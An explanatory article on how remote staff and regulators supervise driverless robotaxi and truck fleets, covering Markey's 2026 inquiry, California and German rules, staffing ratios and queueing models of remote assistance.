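# Human oversight and incident reporting in driverless vehicle fleets

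## How driverless fleets are supervised and regulated

A driverless fleet is a group of cars or trucks that carry people or goods on public roads with nobody at the wheel. Each vehicle has an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does all of the driving while it is engaged. Driverless cars that carry passengers are called robotaxis. Remote staff answer requests from the software, crews fetch cars that get stuck, and public agencies decide where the fleets may run and what the companies must report.

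Waymo, a sister company of Google, leads the United States in paid driverless rides. In November 2026 it recalled 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). It plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

Tesla's fleet is harder to count. On November 17 the Texas state register listed 1,507 driverless Teslas and 1,321 Waymos, according to *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The report adds that a registered car may not yet carry passengers. Many registered cars may not be on the road. By November 26 Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs, its two-seat robotaxis, and riders had spotted 518 of them, according to Hale (2026) in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*. Riders will have missed some cars,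 so at least 518 were on the road. Mileage is a better measure of use. Lambert (2026) estimates in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Waymo drove about seven times as many miles a week as Tesla's robotaxis in October. In total Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles autonomously and Tesla 10 million, though Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not make clear whether its figure includes miles with a human supervisor.

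### What Level 4 promises

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 1, the system handles either steering or speed. At Level 2, it handles both, but a human driver must watch the road the whole time. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, uses the term automated driving system (ADS) only for Levels 3 to 5, according to its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. A Level 3 system does the driving but can call on a person in the vehicle to take over. A Level 4 system must handle all of the driving, including its own failures, without needing a person to take over. It does so only within set places and conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain. A Level 5 system would not have that limit.

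Robotaxis and driverless trucks are Level 4 vehicles. The company that builds the system assigns the level, which describes what the system is designed to do. The level does not measure how well the system drives, and a Level 4 vehicle may still receive human help.

Level 4 is possible in principle because of the minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that a vehicle enters when it cannot or should not continue its trip. An ADS has to reach this state by itself, much as a driver who feels ill pulls over. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked several companies about their remote staff. Aurora's reply letter, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), says that if no one answers a request from one of its driverless trucks, the truck should carry out a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway. The "risk" is mostly that of a collision, so a car that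 stops in a traffic lane may have met the condition and still be blocking a bus or a fire engine.

### The people behind the vehicles

The oldest form of oversight is the safety driver, a person who rides in the vehicle during testing, watches the system and can take over. Each vehicle needs its own safety driver, so labor costs at least as much as in an ordinary taxi, and every company that hopes to earn money from rides wants to operate without them.

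Remote assistance is information or advice that a distant person gives to a driverless vehicle, which continues to drive itself. Remote driving is direct control of the steering, braking or acceleration from a distance. The companies stress this distinction. Aurora, May Mobility and Motional all told Markey that their remote agents, the people who give remote assistance, have no means of driving a vehicle. Tesla told Markey that its agents can drive a car remotely as a last resort, taking control only when it is moving at 2 mph or less and then driving it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. A specially trained agent can use it to prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, but as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that the Chinese companies Baidu and WeRide use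 remote driving.

Fleet monitoring is a separate job in which staff track where all the vehicles are, whether their data links work, and which have stopped. They don't have to watch the road ahead of any particular car. Waymo's most senior agents, its Event Response Team, handle incidents reported through monitoring and other channels, such as collisions and dealings with police officers and tow trucks.

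Motional may send field staff to a vehicle when nobody can resolve a problem remotely, and Tesla's letter mentions field representatives who recover cars manually. Sometimes a police officer gets there first. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes an officer who climbed into a stopped Waymo during an emergency. He needed nearly a minute, while in contact with the company, to switch off the ADS and drive the car into a parking garage.

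### One request, step by step

Suppose a robotaxi comes to a lane that traffic cones partly block, and its software cannot settle on a way through.

1. The car slows or stops. Motional's vehicles are usually stationary or moving very slowly when they request help. Waymo's system also sends requests when it could confidently carry on, as a form of redundancy.
2. The car transmits a question together with a view of its surroundings. Motional's cars attach a proposed plan. At Waymo, the request goes to a free agent with the right certification, since the tasks range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The signal takes about 150 milliseconds to reach a US center and 250 to reach one abroad, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), both medians for one direction.
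3. The agent looks at the scene and answers. The answer may be a yes or a no, an approval of the car's plan, or another route. On average Waymo's cars get their advice within seconds of the request.
4. Meanwhile the ADS stays in charge and goes on processing what its sensors detect. In the "vast majority" of Waymo's requests it resolves the matter before the agent has replied.
5. If an answer does arrive, the ADS checks it against current conditions and follows it, delays it or rejects it. Waymo gives the example of a car that held off from a suggested path because a bicyclist was about to enter it.
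6. The agent goes back to a common pool and takes the next request, probably from another car. If the advice has not worked, the vehicle stays in its minimal risk condition until someone finds another answer or a crew arrives.

The companies themselves supplied this account of their design, and much of their safety case depends on step 5. The check should work well when advice conflicts with something the sensors can detect, such as the bicyclist. It is much weaker when the system needs help interpreting a scene, because the system requested help when it could not interpret the scene reliably itself.

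In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote agent in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The agent never touched the controls, but the answer determined what the car did. With this kind of dependence in mind, the safety researcher Philip Koopman dismisses the argument over who is driving. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), he argues that what matters is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together.

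### Answering requests and watching the road

Waymo says its agents do not continuously monitor a vehicle or a set of vehicles. Tesla's agents watch a queue of help requests and connect to a car only when the company's software assigns them one. Neither company's agents are responsible for watching the cars and stepping in when something looks wrong.

Safety drivers and remote agents can catch different mistakes. An attentive safety driver may notice that the car is about to enter a closed lane even though the ADS has registered nothing unusual. A remote agent learns of trouble only after the ADS has detected a difficulty and sent a request. If the software misreads the lane with full confidence, it sends no request, so no remote agent checks the decision. Remote assistance therefore helps only when the ADS detects its own uncertainty, and other safeguards have to catch its confident errors.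 The agent also starts without context and has a few seconds to understand a street that a safety driver would have been watching for the past ten minutes.

There is a reason to accept supervision without continuous watching. Watching is dull work that people do badly when little happens, and it ties up one person per car. A pool of agents can serve many vehicles. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of about 3,000.

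Under rules that California adopted in April 2026, remote assistants must be able not only to advise a vehicle but also to immobilize it and bring it to a controlled stop, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for legislators. Someone still has to tell the assistants when a vehicle needs to be stopped. To help with this, the rules also require that police and fire services be able to reach, within 30 seconds, remote staff who know the vehicle's situation.

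### Who regulates what

NHTSA is responsible for the safety of vehicles and their equipment across the United States, but it does not license an ADS before a company puts it on the road. Manufacturers may publish voluntary safety self-assessments, which NHTSA neither approves nor comments on, according to the law firm Covington. The agency's main powers apply after deployment, when it collects crash reports from named companies under its Standing General Order, investigates possible defects, and oversees recalls. A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy. For an ADS, the remedy is often a software update, which may not require taking the car to a garage. In June 2026, for example, NHTSA (2026) acknowledged a recall of 3,871 Waymo systems because the software might let a vehicle enter a closed freeway construction zone.

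The NTSB, a federal agency separate from NHTSA, investigates accidents and other incidents, determines their probable cause and issues safety recommendations, but it cannot compel anyone to follow them. Both agencies investigated the Austin school bus incidents. NHTSA opened a defect inquiry in October 2025, and Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles that December. The NTSB was still investigating in March 2026.

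Permission to operate comes from the states, and California's system is the most elaborate. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment, and companies must now go through these stages in order. Cars and other light vehicles need 50,000 test miles at each testing stage and heavy trucks need 500,000, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Applicants must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle and its operation are safe. By June 2026, 36 companies held a permit to test with a driver, and only six had ever received one to test without a driver. The DMV can also withdraw permission, and since April it can restrict a fleet's size, area or hours. In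 November it barred Waymo from the state's freeways, days before the company issued two further recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

A company that wants to carry passengers in California also has to satisfy the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger service. The CPUC collects data on rides. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless trips in the state in September 2026, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The CPUC and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can make conflicting decisions. In August 2023 the CPUC allowed Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, to run a commercial service around the clock. Within days, after a series of disruptive incidents, the DMV got Cruise to halve its fleet.

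### Crashes, violations, stoppages and disengagements

Four kinds of event recur in the record of these fleets, and the authorities learn of them through different channels, if at all.

The broadest reporting requirements apply to crashes. The companies that NHTSA names in its order must report a crash if the automated driving system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of it and the crash caused certain injuries or damage. California now requires the same report from every permit holder, and will continue to do so even if the federal requirement lapses.

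A *traffic violation* can occur without a crash to report, as when a car passes a loading school bus and hits nothing. California police can now write a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" against the manufacturer (from July 2026 according to Covington, or from January according to the Assembly paper). The company then has 72 hours to pass the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer saw a clear danger to others. The police have no duty to send the DMV a copy, so the department depends on the manufacturer to forward the notice. The rules attach no specific penalty to the notice.

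A *disengagement* is a switch from automated to manual control during testing. For years California required annual reports of disengagements, but only for vehicles under a testing permit. The April 2026 rules replaced these reports with other measures, including system failures, hard braking and immobilizations.

Until this year, the DMV learned about stranded robotaxis only through social media and the news. Companies must now report "immobilizations", in which a driverless vehicle stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or a human drives it, on the spot or remotely. This definition excludes a robotaxi that stops in a lane for ten minutes and then drives on once a remote agent answers its request. Such a stop also involves no crash or disengagement, and the DMV's new list of reports does not include requests for remote assistance, so only the company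 has a record of it unless a police officer sees it and writes it up.

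## What companies disclose about remote staff and their numbers

A request for remote assistance usually leaves no public record, so anyone who wants to know how much human help a fleet needs has to ask the company running it. On February 3, 2026, Markey (2026) sent 14 questions each to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He asked how often vehicles request help, where the agents work, how quickly they respond, what licenses they hold, and which crashes or near-misses remote assistance had contributed to. He also asked for internal policies, including the number of vehicles per agent. The next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee that some of the company's agents work in the Philippines.

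All seven companies replied, the last of them on March 26. Five findings appeared on March 31 in the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026):

1. None of the seven would disclose how often agents help their vehicles.
2. Only Waymo uses agents overseas.
3. Only at Waymo does a substantial share of the agents lack a US driver's license.
4. Network delay differs widely between companies, and each decides for itself how much is too much.
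5. All seven said that the ADS would ignore dangerous advice, an assurance that the Austin school bus case puts in doubt.

The companies' refusal to give a request rate matters most. An agent's location and license are easy to report and legislate about, but they reveal little about how heavily a fleet relies on people. In a letter asking NHTSA to investigate, Markey (2026) conceded that remote agents are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup, but he complained that nobody outside the companies can tell how much the vehicles rely on them.

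### Seven refusals

Waymo gave the fullest reasons for withholding its request rate. In its reply, the company said that it tracks requests by city and time of day, and that the number per mile has fallen "materially". But it called the raw count "not material" to judging the ADS, because the count includes redundant requests and the many that the cars resolve themselves. It also called the figure a trade secret that would show competitors how its engineering was progressing and how it planned to staff a larger fleet.

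This argument has some merit. An engineering team could quickly cut the request rate by making the software less likely to request help, which would make the cars less safe. A company that the public judged on its request rate would have a reason to do that. But Markey had also asked for the share of sessions in which a person's input changed the vehicle's plan. That figure would exclude the unneeded requests that Waymo says distort the count, and Waymo withheld it as well.

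May Mobility said that its rate changes too fast to be informative and that, without a standard definition, figures from different companies could mislead. That is true today, and it is a good reason for a regulator to write the definition. Interiano, replying for Aurora, said the frequency "varies" and that the company was confident in its approach. Nuro cited security, privacy and proprietary information. Zoox described its system at some length but gave no rate.

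Tesla reprinted only those of Markey's questions that it chose to answer. It left out 1(c) and 1(f), which cover frequency and latency, as well as the questions about crashes and internal policies. Its closing paragraph mentions trade secrets. These omissions are harder to excuse than the other companies' because Tesla's remote agents may drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort, and nobody outside the company knows how often they do.

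Motional came closest to disclosing whether its vehicles ask for help less often. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions helped a vehicle get around an unusual stationary obstacle. That category now makes up about 6%, so the software evidently handles these obstacles better than it did. But Motional didn't give the total number of interactions, so the percentages don't show whether requests for help fell overall.

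All seven companies refused to disclose their request rates, including whichever has the lowest, so a refusal does not show that a particular company's rate is high.

The companies were little more forthcoming about crashes and near-misses. Motional said that remote assistance had never caused or contributed to one, but its vehicles typically operate with a person on board to supervise, so its agents have had fewer chances to cause harm. Aurora repeated that its agents cannot drive. May Mobility and Zoox pointed to the crash reports they file with NHTSA, and May Mobility also claimed confidentiality. Waymo claimed confidentiality too, weeks after its agent gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin.

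### Where the agents work and how long the signal takes

The companies were more open about geography. When Markey's staff wrote to them again, some supplied figures for latency, the time a signal takes to travel one way between vehicle and agent.

| Company | Where its agents work | Driver's license | One-way latency, in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Coppell, Texas; Pittsburgh | US | Not given |
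| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | US | 100–140 in general, 500 at worst |
| Motional | Las Vegas | US, with a few exceptions for disability | 300 to the agent, 80 back |
| Nuro | United States | US | 200 |
| Tesla | Austin; Palo Alto, California | US, held for at least three years | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona; Michigan; two cities in the Philippines | US or Philippine | 150 for US centers, 250 for those abroad (medians) |
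| Zoox | United States | US | 333 at worst |

Markey asked how long a vehicle's request waits before a person starts to deal with it, and how long the vehicle takes to act after the person answers. The companies mostly gave him the travel time of a signal. Waymo pointed out the difference and added that the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. The wait for a person is probably the larger part of the delay, but there is no public figure for it at the other six companies.

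The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research indicating that a latency of 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous. It acknowledges that no study or federal standard has set a similar limit for remote assistance. A quarter-second delay makes little difference when a stopped car is waiting for a yes or no, provided that the ADS checks the answer against current road conditions. But when a person is steering remotely, a car moving at 10 mph travels more than four feet in 300 milliseconds. Tesla is the only one of the seven companies whose agents may drive at that speed. It gave no latency figure, but said that its software checks the quality of the connection before accepting remote commands.

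Waymo's overseas centers drew the most political criticism. Markey is a Democrat, and on the day Waymo sent its reply, Republican Representative Buddy Carter asked the Transportation Department to investigate the agents in the Philippines, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Waymo argues that physical distance matters much less than network distance, and notes that its two US centers have the same latency although they are more than 1,000 miles apart. Markey's staff reply that latency is still two-thirds higher overseas than in the US. Both are right, but the difference is a tenth of a second in an exchange that takes seconds.

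Security is the better objection. In his letter, Markey raises the possibility that hostile actors could physically take over a foreign center, and his office adds that foreign law may govern the data there. Waymo says it encrypts the link, gives each agent only the tools that agent is certified to use, and keeps the most complex tasks in the United States. It also relies again on the ADS's ability to refuse unsafe advice. These measures should limit what an intruder could do, but they don't remove the risk. Moving the work to the United States would not have prevented the error in Austin, since that agent was in Michigan.

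### Licenses, training and shifts

Markey's office does not consider a Philippine license a substitute for an American one, because the rules of the road differ. Waymo says it trains its overseas agents in the rules of the places they serve and requires them to have a clean driving record and upper-intermediate English. It certifies every agent separately for each type of request, recertifies them every six months, and withdraws certification immediately after a mistake. It randomly tests 45% of its agents for drugs and alcohol every three months.

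Motional's training lasts about 60 days and includes practice on a closed course. At May Mobility, recruits complete a boot camp of several days and a set of simulator tests, then work with live vehicles on private roads, and then support vehicles in traffic under supervision. Tesla prefers people with ride-hailing or other in-vehicle experience and knowledge of the local driving laws. If an audit of past requests finds a gap in someone's knowledge, that person leaves active duty for coaching.

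Working hours vary more than training does. Aurora's agents work 12-hour day or night shifts for three or four days in a row. May Mobility's shifts last seven hours and 45 minutes, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Tesla's agents spend about seven and a half hours in the seat and may not work more than five days in a row. Fatigue probably depends on how busy agents are as well as how long they work, so it is hard to say whose agents are most tired without the request rates that the companies withheld.

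In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance program. It spent several days at one of Waymo's centers and confirmed that the work met the industry's definition of remote assistance and followed its best practice. A consortium of companies wrote the best practice document, and Aurora says it "led the charge" on the definitions. Markey complains that the document fails to identify the safety risks that remote assistance could introduce. The audit is therefore decent evidence that Waymo does what it describes, but weaker evidence that those practices are adequate.

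Training hours and drug tests don't measure the outcome that matters, which is how often agents give a wrong answer and how often the ADS then acts on it. No company gave Markey an error rate, although the companies have at least some of the relevant data. Waymo scores its agents on correctness and handling time, Tesla audits a sample of cases, and May Mobility searches a database of interactions for ones an agent could have handled better.

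### Seventy agents and 3,000 vehicles

In a letter, Waymo classed its staffing ratio as confidential but gave the two figures needed to calculate it. The company had more than 3,000 vehicles in February 2026 and about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, counting the whole fleet.

Waymo has about 43 robotaxis for each remote agent. By the account of Ryan McNamara, its head of operations and a former naval aviator, this ratio measures how much help the fleet can get rather than how thinly each agent's attention is spread, because nobody is watching most of the cars at any given moment. McNamara rejected Markey's comparison of remote agents to aircraft dispatchers, who share responsibility for a flight with its captain. He wrote that a dispatcher follows a flight for its whole journey, while a Waymo agent answers one question and moves on. Axios'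 *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* describes the agents as "overseeing" some 3,000 robotaxis, which suggests more constant monitoring than McNamara describes.

The ratio does put a ceiling on the help. Assume that an agent deals with one vehicle at a time and, generously, that every agent is busy every minute. In one hour, 70 agents can then give 70 hours of help, while 3,000 vehicles accumulate 3,000 hours of vehicle time:

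70 ÷ 3,000 = 2.3%

So an average vehicle could have a person's help for at most 84 seconds in each hour. Parked cars need little help, however, and if only half the fleet is in service, the sum changes to:

70 ÷ 1,500 = 4.7%

If half of Waymo's vehicles are in service in an average hour, which is a reasonable guess, there are 21 of them per agent, and each can get at most 168 seconds of help per hour. Waymo said it was driving more than 4 million miles a week, or about 190 miles per vehicle per day. At 15 mph, which is plausible for city traffic, each vehicle would be driving for just under 13 hours a day.

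Remote staff are far too few to be secretly driving the cars, contrary to a popular suspicion. Even at the higher of these percentages, a car in service operates without their help more than 95% of the time.

Companies disclose much less about how often their cars request help. Waymo's four million miles a week is about 23,800 miles an hour, or 340 miles for each of the 70 agents on duty. If each request takes 30 seconds of an agent's time, an agent can handle 120 an hour, so the 70 agents could handle a request from every car every 2.8 miles. If each takes two minutes, they could handle one every 11 miles. Waymo's actual rate may be far lower than either. Requests that the ADS settles before an agent looks at them take hardly any agent time, so the staffing figure puts no limit on their number.

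Markey's letter repeats a 2021 Reuters account in which an anonymous former Waymo remote operator said he had to intervene about 30 times a day. That would be a light load by the arithmetic above, but it describes one person's job in a much smaller operation, with software several generations older than today's.

The ceiling also doesn't distinguish between kinds of help. An agent who confirms that a cabin is clean and one who tells a car that a school bus isn't loading children may each spend ten seconds on the task, but that time doesn't measure the consequences of a mistake.

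Demand for help is also uneven. A power cut or a big concert can leave many cars needing help at once, and the wait then depends on how many agents are free, which queueing models capture better than averages do. Waymo uses its request data to schedule staff but has not published the number of agents on duty at peak times or the longest wait. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its agents are in real time and, when they run short, can add staff, move sessions to another center or make fewer robotaxis available. The last option is a sensible fallback because it reduces demand for help without leaving cars waiting.

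Staffing 70 desks around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or 294 people working 40 hours each. Allowing for holidays, sickness and training, Waymo probably employed at least 300 agents. That works out to only about ten vehicles for each agent employed. This count excludes the crews who retrieve stuck cars, as well as mechanics, cleaners and depot staff. Waymo described the agents as a "relatively small portion" of the staff supporting its fleet.

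The February figure is also dated. Waymo's fleet had grown to about 4,500 vehicles by November, and its staffing may have changed too, since the company had told Markey that staffing would change with the request rate. Dividing the November fleet by February's 70 agents gives 64 vehicles per agent, but that ratio may be wrong for November.

### Cruise in 2023, and the Chinese ratios

In November 2023, Mickle, Metz and Lu reported in *The New York Times* that Cruise had 1.5 workers for every vehicle, and that workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Many readers took this to mean that a robotaxi needed more labor than a taxi.

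Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, responded on the forum Hacker News. He wrote that the mileage figure measured how often cars opened a remote session, and that the cars resolved many of these sessions themselves before a person looked. He said cars received remote assistance for 2–4% of their driverless time. He believed that the 1.5 workers included people who cleaned, charged and maintained the cars. He also said Cruise had deliberately overstaffed its small fleet to handle bursts of requests. Days later, Cruise told CNBC that its cars asked for help every four to five miles and that it had about one remote agent for every 15 to 20 driverless vehicles in operation.

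The fleet had either 1.5 workers per vehicle or about one agent for every 17 vehicles, depending on who counts as staff. Both figures may well have been accurate. The first is relevant to whether the business can make money, and the second to how much help the vehicles needed with driving.

Cruise's disclosure was much more useful than anything Markey obtained in 2026, because it included how much time agents actually spent helping vehicles. With one agent for every 15 to 20 vehicles, agents could have helped for at most 5–6.7% of vehicle time. They actually helped for 2–4% of it, so they were busy for between 30% and 80% of their shifts. If Waymo's agents had been as busy as the middle of that range, they would have been helping for about 1.3% of its vehicles' time with the whole fleet in service, or 2.6% with half of it. These Waymo figures are illustrations rather than estimates, since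 its agents could be much busier or much less busy than Cruise's were.

China's transport ministry issued trial guidelines in December 2023 that allow fully driverless robotaxis to rely on remote safety officers, with at least one officer for every three vehicles. Pony.ai, a Chinese operator, told investors in 2025 that it expected to reach 30 vehicles per remote assistant by the end of that year. The two ratios are hard to reconcile unless the ministry's officers and Pony.ai's assistants do different jobs, or local authorities have allowed the company to assign more vehicles to each person.

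| Fleet or rule | Vehicles per remote agent | Vehicles counted | Most vehicle time that help could fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese guidelines, 2023 | 3 at most | In operation | 33% |
| Cruise, 2023 | 15–20 | In operation | 5–6.7% |
| Pony.ai, target for end of 2025 | 30 | Not stated | 3.3% |
| Waymo, February 2026 | 43 | Whole fleet | 2.3% |
| Waymo, February 2026 | 21 | Half the fleet, assumed in service | 4.7% |

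Counting only vehicles in service, Waymo has 21 vehicles per agent, barely more than Cruise's 15 to 20. Waymo's ratio otherwise appears more than twice as high as Cruise's, mostly because the two counts don't cover the same kinds of vehicles. The staffing figures also don't show that Waymo's cars request help less often than Cruise's did. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 agents could have handled one every four or five miles across Waymo's whole mileage, with time to spare. Waymo's software is very probably better than Cruise's was in 2023, but showing that requires evidence other than the ratio of vehicles to agents.

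The Chinese minimum reflects a different job, in which staff may have to drive a car remotely. They need to know what the car is doing before trouble starts, and three cars may already be a lot to follow. An agent who only responds to requests can serve many more. The ratio of cars to staff therefore means little without a description of the work. Tesla and Zoox gave Markey no ratio.

### What the law asks of remote staff

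The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* now sets detailed, separate requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants. The DMV rewrote its definitions of the two roles to match SAE's after companies objected to its earlier draft, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

Section 227.38 sets rules for remote drivers similar to the state's rules for people behind a wheel. The company must name each remote driver to the DMV, which issues a permit. A remote driver must have held a license for the previous three years with no more than one violation point and no at-fault crash that injured or killed someone, and must have no conviction for drunk or drugged driving in the past ten years. The company must also explain how it will assess and reduce fatigue. Remote drivers of heavy trucks must follow the same limits on working hours as truckers in the cab.

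Section 227.40 sets lighter requirements for remote assistants. An assistant needs a valid driver's license, and the company has to train and certify them for each type of request. The section doesn't specify a US license, so a Philippine one may well be enough. It also doesn't require an individual permit, a clean record or a fatigue assessment. A company therefore has a good deal to gain from keeping its staff in the assistant category. An agent who took over a Tesla at 10 mph on a California street would clearly be a remote driver. Waymo's unused tool for prompting a stopped car to move off a fast road is a less clear case.

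California requires a company to describe how it assigns requests and how it decides how many agents must be available at a given time, but sets no staffing ratio. This is probably wiser than a fixed ratio, which would be too strict for fleets whose vehicles rarely request help and too lax for those whose vehicles request it constantly. But the DMV must be able to tell a good method from a bad one, which is difficult without the request rate.

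Before testing or deploying vehicles without a driver, companies must also include remote operations in their safety case. They must explain what triggers a request, what the agent can see and how long responses take. They must also give average and maximum latencies, along with the tests showing that operations can cope with them. The DMV should therefore receive several of the figures that Markey asked for and didn't get. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends the rules on remote drivers and assistants to commercial fleets, so they cover Waymo's paid rides as well as test vehicles.

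Germany started earlier and requires more of each staff member. Its Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, creates the role of technical supervisor, who can switch off a driverless vehicle's system and approve maneuvers that the vehicle proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch all the time, but must respond when the vehicle signals a problem and contact the passengers if it stops in a minimal risk condition. Germany doesn't fix a ratio of supervisors to vehicles either. Under a 2022 ordinance, the supervisor needs a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, and a license for the type of vehicle. The technical qualification makes most sense if the main task is diagnosing faulty vehicles, since a mechanical engineering degree seems irrelevant to judging, for example, whether a bus is loading children.

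The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance, though members of Congress have introduced several bills that touch on it. In January 2026, shortly before the inquiry, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced the AV Safety Data Act, which would require companies to report miles traveled, unplanned stoppages and injuries. The announcement did not list request rates. When the inquiry's findings came out in March, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) promised another bill on remote agents' location and qualifications, latency, and reporting.

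In July, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. It would set national standards to keep driverless vehicles from getting in the way of emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). California already requires a company to direct its vehicles away from an emergency area within two minutes of an official's message.

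Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026) reports that the BUILD America 250 Act, a transportation package from May 2026, would require remote assistants, remote drivers and dispatchers for autonomous commercial vehicles to be physically in the United States or its territories. The provision is aimed at trucks, so it would apparently not affect Waymo's centers in the Philippines. It may add little cost for truck companies. Aurora's agents are all in the country already, and Bot Auto, another driverless truck company, said in August that it would also use US-based agents (Guthrie, *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations*, 2026).

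## Experiments and models on how many vehicles one person can help

Whether 70 agents are enough for Waymo's 3,000 vehicles depends on how often the vehicles request help and how long each request takes to answer. Researchers have calculated how many people are needed for a given request rate and answer time, first for robots in general and later for driverless cars.

### The fan-out formula

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich proposed fan-out, an estimate of how many robots one person can operate at once. Fan-out depends on neglect tolerance and interaction effort. Neglect tolerance is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction effort is roughly the time a person has to spend on the robot when it needs attention.

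fan-out = (neglect tolerance + interaction effort) ÷ interaction effort

A robot that works alone for nine minutes and then needs a person for one minute takes up a tenth of that person's time, so one person can run ten of them.

Olsen and Goodrich divide interaction effort into four parts: choosing which robot to attend to, understanding its situation, deciding what it should do, and turning that decision into a command. A robotaxi company can shorten most of these. A queue can assign the next car to an agent, and a car that proposes its own route leaves the agent little to plan or type. But the agent still has to understand an unfamiliar street, and Olsen and Goodrich think this step probably limits fan-out the most, however capable the robots are.

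Suppose that a robotaxi requests help once an hour and that each answer takes 30 seconds. The car then runs alone for the other 3,570 seconds:

(3,570 + 30) ÷ 30 = 120

By this formula, one person could help 120 cars, or 90 if that person needs ten more seconds to take in each new scene.

The formula has no term for waiting. Those 120 cars would fill the agent's whole hour, so they could avoid waiting only if each made its request just as the agent finished with the one before. Real requests come at random times. If the answers also vary in length around the 30-second average, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about four minutes.

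Olsen and Goodrich concede that the equation "does not tell the whole story", because every added robot gives the person more to remember and makes each interaction longer. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) point out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that the equation also leaves out false alarms. These matter for a company like Waymo, whose cars send redundant requests.

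A worse problem arises if a company measures neglect tolerance by the time between requests for help. A car that drives past a loading school bus without making one would then appear to need no attention.

### A shared pool of agents

Waymo's agents share the incoming requests, much as the staff of a call center share calls, and engineers have used queueing theory to size telephone systems for more than a century. Hampshire, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond safety drivers*, applied it to driverless vehicles. The calculation starts from the load, which is the average number of agents busy at once:

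load = requests per hour × hours per answer

Take a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, and assume that each makes one request an hour and that an answer takes 30 seconds:

3,000 × (30 ÷ 3,600) = 25

Twenty-five agents are busy on average, which is also what the fan-out of 120 implies. But a company that employed exactly 25 would soon have a long queue, because requests bunch together by chance and agents can't make up for the minutes when they had nothing to do. A few more agents make a large difference. These figures come from the standard formula for a queue with random arrivals, known as Erlang C:

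| Agents on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait for those requests |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 78% | 30 seconds |
| 30 | 25% | 6 seconds |
| 35 | 4% | 3 seconds |
| 41 | 0.2% | 2 seconds |

Seventy agents would almost never keep a car waiting, and they would be idle for nearly two-thirds of their time.

Now assume that each vehicle makes four requests an hour and that an answer takes 60 seconds:

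12,000 × (60 ÷ 3,600) = 200

This fleet needs at least 200 agents. Seventy can answer only 4,200 of the 12,000 requests made each hour, so the backlog initially grows by 7,800 requests an hour. Growth then slows because cars already waiting have no reason to send another request. If each car still driving keeps requesting help at the same rate, more than half the fleet is waiting after 30 minutes. The queue eventually settles with about 1,050 cars driving, 70 getting help and nearly 1,900 waiting for about 27 minutes each.

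All of these inputs are assumptions. Waymo's fleet keeps moving, so its normal load must be below 70. But the load can rise quickly because it depends on the number of requests multiplied by the length of each answer. In an hour when requests quadruple and answers take twice as long, the load rises eightfold.

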